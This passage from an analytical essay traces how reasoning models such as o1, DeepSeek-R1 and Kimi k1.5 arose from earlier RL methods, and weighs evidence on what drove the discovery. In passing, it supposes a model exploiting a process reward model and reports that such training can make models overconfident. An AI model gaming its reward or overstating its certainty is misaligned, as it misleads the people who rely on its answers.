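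Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, brought this penalty to a large pre-trained language model. They cite Jaques's work as its source. People chose the best of four pieces of text, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and the policy was then trained on

R = r − β × log(π / ρ)

Here r is the reward model's score, π is the probability of the text under the policy, ρ is its probability under the original model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and a text is 20 times as probable under the policy as under the original model, the penalty is 0.1 × log 20, or about 0.3.

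Their update method, PPO, came from general reinforcement learning. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced the clipping later used in GRPO and illustrated it with a continuous control problem, a type of task common in robotics.

At OpenAI, Ziegler and colleagues wanted to train models on tasks that only people can judge. They wrote that rewards computed by a program were often poor substitutes for what people want, and that learning rewards from people was a key to making reinforcement learning safe for real tasks. OpenAI's alignment team developed the approach further in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT.

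Developers train reasoning models with the same methods, on tasks where a program can judge the result quite well. The penalty is less important there. It was partly meant to keep the policy close to text on which the reward model was reliable, and an answer checker doesn't lose accuracy in the same way when the policy's writing changes. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), many developers who adapted human-feedback code for reasoning have turned the penalty off. DeepSeek and Moonshot kept one, but they measured drift from recent versions of the policy.

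### A group average in place of a value model

Human-feedback researchers also found that they could do without PPO's value model. *Back to Basics* (2024) argues that PPO is needlessly complicated for a model that is already extensively pre-trained. In its experiments, plain REINFORCE beat PPO by 3.2 to 20.3 percentage points in win rate. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), a variant the paper credits to Kool and colleagues (2019), did better still.

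RLOO compares each response with the average of the *other* responses to the same prompt. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer has one right answer among the other seven, so its weight is 1 − 1/7, or +0.86. Each wrong answer gets 0 − 2/7, or −0.29. For a group of G answers, one can rearrange the formula:

rᵢ − (average of the others) = G / (G − 1) × (rᵢ − average of all)

The part in brackets on the right is the weight that k1.5's algorithm gives an answer before it applies its penalty for drift. With eight answers, the two methods differ only by a constant factor of 8/7. GRPO also divides by the spread of the rewards.

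### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gets its name

*Tulu 3* (2024), the report on the open model that Lambert's team built, gave the practice its usual name in November 2024, two months after OpenAI released o1-preview. The team kept the objective used for training on human feedback but replaced the reward model with a function that checks the answer. After training the model on human preferences, they applied the method, using PPO, to mathematics and to instructions that a program can check. The report calls this "a novel method" but acknowledges that others had already done it for mathematics and says that the underlying principle is common in reinforcement learning.

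*DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO, but DeepSeek did not combine it with a plain answer checker until R1-Zero. Later papers often simplify this history. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces the outcome-reward idea to *DeepSeekMath* and *Tulu 3*, and *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) presents GRPO as a recipe introduced for training with verifiable rewards.

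| Part | Early uses | Original aim | In R1 and k1.5? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written working before the answer | Ling and colleagues, 2017; Wei and colleagues, 2022 | solve word problems | both |
| Training on samples that succeed | Liang and colleagues, 2016; Anthony and colleagues, 2017; Zelikman and colleagues, 2022 | answer questions; play Hex; reason better | R1's third stage; k1.5's warm-up used verified chains |
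| Reward from running a program | Liang and colleagues, 2016; Le and colleagues, 2022 | write correct programs | both, for code |
| Many solutions labelled by final answer | Cobbe and colleagues, 2021 | train a verifier | both, but as rewards for the policy |
| Verifier that picks the answer | Cobbe and colleagues, 2021 | get more from a given model size | neither, in the main training loop |
| Penalty for drift | Jaques and colleagues, 2016; Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | better melodies; learning from human judgement | both |
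| Average reward in place of a value model | Liang and colleagues, 2016; *Back to Basics*, 2024 | answer questions; simpler human-feedback training | both |

### The case for engineering practice

Although these parts were available early, reasoning models appeared only in 2024. Engineers have a good explanation for the delay: the simple method needed a much better starting model and a lot more computing power.

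Liang and colleagues used an outcome reward and an average baseline in 2016, but their network started from random parameters. So few of its programs earned any reward that training was slow and often got stuck, and the team had to keep training it on the best programs they had found. R1-Zero started from a stronger base model, which can make a reward useful when it would otherwise almost always be zero. It already averaged 15.6% on AIME when its training began, and at that rate about 93% of groups of 16 answers contain a right one.

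The other results fit this explanation. Chain-of-thought prompting hurt small models and helped large ones. A single reward per program made CodeRL's small model worse, and DeepSeek's early runs on its smaller models brought no meaningful gain on AIME. Researchers added critics and verifiers partly to make up for weak models, and some of these additions soon became unnecessary. Wei and colleagues gave a 540-billion-parameter model eight examples and no extra training, and it beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 with a trained verifier. The larger model had three times as many parameters, so this isn't a fair test of the two methods, but scale is what the engineers say made the difference.

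On this view, most of the progress came from the people who built better base models, collected problems, wrote tests and kept thousands of chips busy processing long responses. The evidence is suggestive but incomplete, because model size, pre-training data, response length and the number of samples all grew together, and none of these papers varies them one at a time.

The argument also applies only where answers can be checked. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* notes that rule-based rewards don't extend to complex tasks. The position paper *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) accepts that the method works in checkable fields but argues that researchers should treat gains in "reasoning" as provisional until they have controlled for side effects. For example, models trained this way may answer "I don't know" less often and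 express more confidence than their accuracy justifies.

### Borrowed parts

Researchers from the other two lines could fairly object that engineers are claiming credit for methods they borrowed. Zelikman and colleagues took inspiration from a program that plays Hex, and Thomas Hubert worked on both AlphaZero and AlphaCode. The engineers borrowed even more from human-feedback training, since *Tulu 3* describes its method as the human-feedback objective with one component replaced. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) still presents RLOO and GRPO together as algorithms for human-feedback training.

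Human-feedback researchers had borrowed most of these methods. REINFORCE dates from 1992, PPO came from general reinforcement learning, and the drift penalty came from work on generating melodies and molecules. The researchers contributed a working system for large language models, which could sample responses, score them and update the model without ruining its writing. They mostly wanted to train models on things that a program couldn't score, but by 2024 a developer who had trained a chatbot on human feedback already had most of the code needed to train a reasoning model.

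The influence of research on games is harder to establish. Expert Iteration clearly influenced STaR, but Liang and colleagues had used a similar loop on language, with no game involved, a few months before Expert Iteration. They wanted to answer questions more accurately, so their work belongs to the engineering line, although they too compare their method with common practice in reinforcement learning.

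The recipe also depends on some borrowed parts more than others. Many developers now leave out the drift penalty, and Zelikman and colleagues dropped the tree search when they adapted Expert Iteration. All these recipes keep the check on the final answer, which Liang and colleagues, Cobbe and colleagues and the CodeRL team all used to get more correct answers.

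## Can a recipe show which research was needed to find it?

A recipe can show which parts are enough to build a reasoning model today. It says much less about how researchers found the method, and almost nothing about how long they would have taken without one of the three lines of research. Arguments about credit often mix these up, so it helps to separate three claims:

| Claim about process reward models (PRMs) | What R1's recipe shows | What else we would need |
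| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers can now build a reasoning model without one | true, because DeepSeek did it | nothing |
| PRM research helped OpenAI find the method | nothing | OpenAI's records of its own work |
| Without PRM research, OpenAI would have found it later | nothing | evidence from people who got there without it |

Suppose OpenAI had trained an early model with a PRM, seen the model exploit it, and so switched to an answer checker. PRM research would have helped produce the final recipe, even though the recipe contained no PRM. The penalty for drift is nearly the opposite case. DeepSeek took it from earlier work, so that work did contribute to R1. But many developers now train without the penalty, so they would probably have lost little time if nobody had invented it.

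### Recipes written after o1

DeepSeek and Moonshot published their reports four months after OpenAI released o1-preview. By then, they knew that reinforcement learning on chains of thought worked, that accuracy kept rising with more compute, and roughly what a self-correcting chain of thought looked like.

OpenAI's launch post helps other teams a lot, even without the details. A team with ten plausible methods, only one of which works, and money for three large training runs has a 30% chance of trying the right one if it chooses at random. If the post lets it rule out six of the ten, the chance rises to 75%. The post also gives the team a reason to keep going if its first run disappoints.

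*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* calls o1 "the first reasoning model", and *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) describes o1 as the inspiration for R1. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, says in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that OpenAI worked on reasoning for years, and that reasoning then spread to Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic within a few months. Either the method was much easier to copy than to find, or the other companies were already close to finding it themselves.

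DeepSeek was at least fairly close, since it had published GRPO in early 2024. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* also reports an experiment that applied R1-Zero's method to a small model, Qwen2-Math-7B, probably after o1 came out. One sentence in the paper could mean that the experiment came before o1, which would be important evidence of independent discovery. It more likely means that only the base model came before o1, because DeepSeek explains that it wanted a base model that had never seen a reasoning model's output, and for that only the base model's release date (August 2024) matters.

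R1 and k1.5 are therefore weak evidence about the research that led to o1. We have to rely mostly on what OpenAI's researchers have said about it.

### What OpenAI's researchers remember

McGrew says that OpenAI began experimenting with test-time compute around 2020, just after training GPT-3, and started developing the idea of reasoning in 2021.

Giambattista Parascandolo joined OpenAI that year, and at an OpenAI forum event in October 2024 he showed some of his slides from that time. In one example, a shop sells 29 bags of potatoes and then 17 more, each weighing 7 kilos. GPT-3 answered 46 kilos, which is the number of bags. When he asked it to think first, it worked out 203 and 119 kilos and added them to get 322. The improvement wasn't reliable, and GPT-3 couldn't think for long. People rarely write down their inner monologue, so there was little text that could teach a model to do better.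 Parascandolo says many people hoped that reinforcement learning would let a model develop its own way of reasoning.

The old slides, which are better evidence than memories, suggest that OpenAI had found a form of chain-of-thought prompting before Wei and colleagues published theirs in 2022. If so, their paper probably wasn't essential to o1. Chain-of-thought prompting itself may still have been essential, but several groups were finding it at about the same time, so losing any one of them wouldn't have delayed it much.

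Hunter Lightman, whose account starts later, told Sequoia Capital that he and his colleagues had built "various different bespoke systems" for mathematics during his two and a half years at OpenAI. Then a model trained with the new method, after "a bunch of fixes and changes", scored higher than all of them. Its chains of thought also contained backtracking, which he had not expected from a model that only predicts the next token.

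He doesn't say what the bespoke systems were. *Let's Verify Step by Step* came out during those years, so a PRM that reranked solutions may well have been one of them. If so, the new method beat the best-known product of oversight research at its own task. The older systems could still have contributed problem sets, tests and a baseline score.

Noam Brown's account gives more support to game search. He joined OpenAI after ChatGPT came out, with the idea that language models should think before answering, as game-playing programs do. Lightman says that Brown kept asking why they didn't let the model think for longer, and that the model got better each time they tried it. That fits Brown's own account, in which backtracking appeared once they tried longer thinking as a baseline.

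Brown brought a conviction from games that apparently affected what the team tried. But if McGrew is right, OpenAI had been experimenting with test-time compute at least two years before Brown arrived, so his conviction may have sped up the work without being the origin of the idea.

Brown also credits OpenAI's leadership, which kept paying for research in this direction after early setbacks. That continued funding can't be credited to any of the three lines. Lightman adds that academic researchers who join OpenAI used to be surprised by how many of its problems are engineering problems.

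These accounts have the usual weaknesses of testimony. The speakers were explaining a success in public, and their employer limited what they could say about the method. People also tend to remember the part they worked on. Parascandolo talks about prompting, Lightman about mathematics and Brown about thinking time, and all three could be right.

### Names on the contributor list

OpenAI's list of contributors to o1 makes the connection with oversight research look very strong. Four people who wrote *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Karl Cobbe, Vineet Kosaraju and Ilya Sutskever) are listed as "foundational contributors", as is Brown. Seven of the 12 people who wrote the 2021 verifier paper are also on the list. Besides Cobbe and Kosaraju, they include Jerry Tworek, who led the project, and Mark Chen and Lukasz Kaiser, who also had leadership roles. Nat McAleese, the first author of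 the paper on critics, was a core contributor.

This shows that people who knew the earlier work well were in a position to use it. But Cobbe could have brought at least three things from the verifier project, and the list would be the same in each case. He could have brought the idea of a trained verifier, and OpenAI could have used one to reward o1. He could have brought the lesson that verifiers are easy to fool, and argued for an answer checker instead. Or he could have brought his skill at collecting problems and training large models, which would have been useful with any reward.

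We should also expect some overlap whatever the method was, because few people at OpenAI knew how to make language models do mathematics, and it would have been odd to leave them out of a project on reasoning. The figure of seven out of 12 is informative only when compared with the share of OpenAI's other researchers from 2021 who worked on o1.

Jonathan Uesato, first author on DeepMind's 2022 study of process feedback, is on the list too, but only among those who tested o1 for dangerous capabilities. Someone who saw his name without his role might wrongly take it as evidence that he worked on the reward.

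A design document that cites the earlier paper, or training code derived from the earlier project, would be better evidence that an idea was carried over. OpenAI hasn't published either.

### Was the base model the missing piece?

Perhaps none of these ideas was what held people back, and researchers were simply waiting for a better base model, as the case for engineering practice suggests. We can put this as a rule:

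date of discovery = the later of (date when base models are good enough, date when somebody tries the method at scale)

Suppose, using invented dates, that base models became good enough in early 2024 and that somebody was ready to try the method in 2022. If nobody would have been ready until 2023 without human-feedback research, the discovery would still have come in 2024. If nobody would have been ready until 2026, it would have come two years later. A line of research can therefore have helped cause a discovery without making it happen any sooner.

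DeepSeek's experience supports the idea that the base model mattered. Reinforcement learning had failed on its models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, but models with 32, 230 and 671 billion all improved substantially. These models also differed in design and training data, and the 32-billion-parameter one came from Qwen, another company's model family, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

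Qwen2-Math-7B did well despite being as small as one of the models that failed. After about 10,000 updates with R1-Zero's method, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary fine-tuned version of the same model. It had been specialised for mathematics, which suggests that the right training data can partly make up for size. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) cites supporting evidence from another experiment, in which a model that had stopped improving under reinforcement learning began to improve again after its developers continued its pre-training on text rich in certain reasoning behaviours.

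A weaker base model can also learn things from a stronger model's outputs that it can't find itself. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with large-scale reinforcement learning for over 10,000 steps, and the model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024. A model of the same size that DeepSeek instead fine-tuned on R1's outputs scored 72.6%.

Some of the web pages used to train the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, contained answers written by OpenAI's models. OpenAI had trained its chatbots on human feedback, and their answers often explain each step. If DeepSeek-V3-Base learned to reason partly from those pages, then oversight research contributed to R1-Zero through its data, and the recipe's list of parts would not show that.

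The pages probably contained little of o1's own reasoning, since OpenAI hid o1's chains of thought from users. The result for Qwen2-Math-7B also shows that the method can work on a model released before o1. That model may still have been trained on answers from ChatGPT. Such answers are probably unnecessary, though, given the example of MAI-Thinking-1, whose developers tried to keep all AI-generated text out of pre-training.

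### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

If the base model could already solve the problems, pre-training deserves more of the credit and the reward less. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem and measuring pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

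Here is how training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256. Suppose there are only two problems:

| | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | pass@1 | pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The base model rarely solves either problem in a single attempt, but with 256 attempts it will almost certainly solve A and has a 92% chance of solving B. The trained model solves A reliably but no longer solves B.

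Yue and colleagues found this pattern with models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen2.5 family. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. By contrast, a model fine-tuned on R1's outputs beat its base model at every number of attempts. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning had made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce, while learning from a stronger model had added new abilities.

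A model with hundreds of attempts will sometimes reach the right answer by luck, as in the lucky trace for the baker's rolls. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that this makes pass@k unreliable, because base models often reach right answers through wrong or incomplete reasoning. Yue and colleagues had anticipated this objection and read the working on some of the hardest problems. The base model had at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of 25 such problems on GSM8K and for five of six on AIME 2024. They also found the same pattern in programming, where it is very hard to pass all the tests by luck. This is a good defence, though six AIME problems is a very small sample.

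More recent results are mixed. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same crossover for Qwen3-14B, with pass@1 up 2.1 points and pass@64 down from 0.667 to 0.633. It concludes that reinforcement learning "does not expand" what a model can do. This result doesn't support such a strong conclusion. On a benchmark of 30 problems, such as one year of AIME, a fall of that size would mean one fewer problem solved.

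*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes a more controlled test, in which the researchers chose the training data for each stage. Reinforcement learning added ability, raising pass@128 by up to 42%, but only on problems slightly harder than those in pre-training. It added nothing on problems that pre-training already covered or that were far too hard for the model. This is consistent with GRPO, which needs a policy that sometimes succeeds. It also suggests that Yue and colleagues' result may depend on which problems the developers chose for training.

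Nobody has published this comparison for R1-Zero and its base model. DeepSeek reports that R1 solves 90.0% of AIME 2024 problems at least once in 64 attempts, but gives no such figure for DeepSeek-V3-Base. R1-Zero also trained for much longer than most of the models in these studies. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) mentions a report that prolonged training does expand the set of problems a model can solve.

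Even if Yue and colleagues are right about R1-Zero, the training still did something valuable. A base model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts is of little use unless someone can identify the correct attempt. Majority voting often can't do this. With 64 samples per problem, it raised GPT-4o's score on AIME 2024 only from 9.3% to 13.4%. But how credit should be assigned depends heavily on whether the reward taught the model to reason or made it reason more reliably.

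### Rewards from a coin toss

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) casts doubt on whether the reward has to be correct at all. The team, which is not the one behind DeepSeekMath-V2, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. The model's score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Co-author Nathan Lambert had earlier argued that o1 could have learned from outcome rewards without search.

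*Spurious Rewards* traces the gains from random rewards to the limit GRPO puts on changes in probability. If the limit is 20% in either direction, a token that starts at 90% can fall only to 72%, but it can rise freely because 1.2 × 90% is more than 100%. Random rewards push equally hard both ways, so on balance common tokens become more common, and training strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math-7B tends to write code as part of its working, without running it, and its answers are more often right when it does. The share of its responses with such code rose from 65% to over 90% during training. Random rewards often brought no gain for models from the Llama3 and OLMo2 families.

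Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suggested a simpler explanation, that Qwen had already seen the test problems in training. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a newer benchmark, neither model could complete any of the problems. The team then trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems. Rewarding correct answers improved the model steadily, even beyond what the researchers took to be the base model's ceiling. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model.

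Their findings also affect Yue and colleagues' study, which relied heavily on Qwen2.5 and included MATH-500 and AIME 2024. A base model that has memorised a solution may recall it in one of 256 attempts, which would make its ability look broader than it is. Memorisation can't fully explain the crossover, because Yue and colleagues also saw it with a Llama model.

Memorisation doesn't seem to explain all the gains from random rewards either. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that random rewards can help even without contaminated data. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers used random rewards to train an OLMo-2 model. The prompts told it to solve a mathematics problem and show its reasoning, but had random tokens in place of the problem. The model's accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. When the researchers removed the instruction and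 left only the random tokens, the outcome was very different. They saw the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The prompts contained no problem to remember, so the training seems to have strengthened a general habit of working through mathematics.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, describes the question as open. It also reports that the gains from random rewards largely disappeared on AIME 2025, an exam too recent for the model to have memorised.

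That last point supports R1's case. After training with R1-Zero's method, Qwen2-Math-7B scored 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 4.6% for the ordinary fine-tuned version. The exam came after the base model's release, so the model can't have memorised it in pre-training. DeepSeek didn't run a control with random rewards, but they seem unlikely to have worked as well. The safest conclusion is only that a large gain on MATH-500 by a Qwen2.5 model is poor evidence for the reward that produced it. Many of the small-scale studies that followed R1 depend on such gains.

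### Missing failures and missing comparisons

Developers mostly publish what worked. When someone at the OpenAI forum event asked about failed directions, the o1 team answered that there were "probably hundreds of failures" and named none. DeepSeek described only two of its failures, process reward models (PRMs) and tree search.

This affects the three lines unequally, because the final recipe shows research that supplied one of its parts but not research that helped by failing. Both PRMs and tree search may have helped in that way. McGrew says he used to read academic papers and recognise things OpenAI had found long before, so publication dates are also an unreliable guide to who found what first.

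The developers left out some informative comparisons. DeepSeek didn't report a run of R1-Zero with a process reward model added to the answer checker, or one with random rewards. Moonshot didn't train a version of k1.5 with tree search. OpenAI hasn't published any comparison of rewards for o1.

### Experiments and records that would settle it

Other researchers could do some of this work now:

| Experiment | What the result would mean |
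| --- | --- |
| Train base models from 2021 to 2024 with R1-Zero's method | If the 2022 models learn to correct themselves, people could have found the method earlier. If only the 2024 models do, better ideas about rewards would have saved little time. |
| Train one base model with an answer checker, a PRM, both, or a coin toss, using equal compute | The differences would show how much each reward adds to what the base model can already do. |
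| Give the base and trained models 1,000 attempts each at newly written problems, and have people read the working | If the trained model solves problems that the base model never does, training probably added ability. |
| Add a missing skill to the base model, then repeat the reinforcement learning | If training now succeeds where it failed, the missing skill was the obstacle. |

For the first experiment, researchers would have to extend the older models' context before training them on long chains of thought, because those models could read only short texts. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* offers a less demanding variant. Its researchers applied reinforcement learning to one model at different points in its pre-training, and found that this reliably expanded what the model could do only when its size and data had already given it enough ability. *What Outcome RL Buys* notes that nobody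 has yet run the last experiment, which would supply the missing content and test whether reinforcement learning then makes use of it.

The cost wouldn't be prohibitive. Training three base models with each of four rewards would take 12 runs, or about $2.4 million at R1-Zero's estimated $202,000 per run. Labelling steps for the process reward model would be an additional cost.

Experiments like these could show which ideas work and how early they could have worked. To learn which ones OpenAI used, we would need its dated records of training runs. The most useful records would cover the first model that backtracked: where its rewards and problems came from, which older code it used, and what the team had tried and dropped in the months before.

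The best evidence on the claim about delay would come from other companies' records from before 12 September 2024. If DeepSeek or Google already had models that learned long, self-correcting chains of thought from outcome rewards, the discovery didn't depend on the particular people at OpenAI. Such evidence still wouldn't show what would have happened without human-feedback training or AlphaGo, because researchers at all these companies were already familiar with both.
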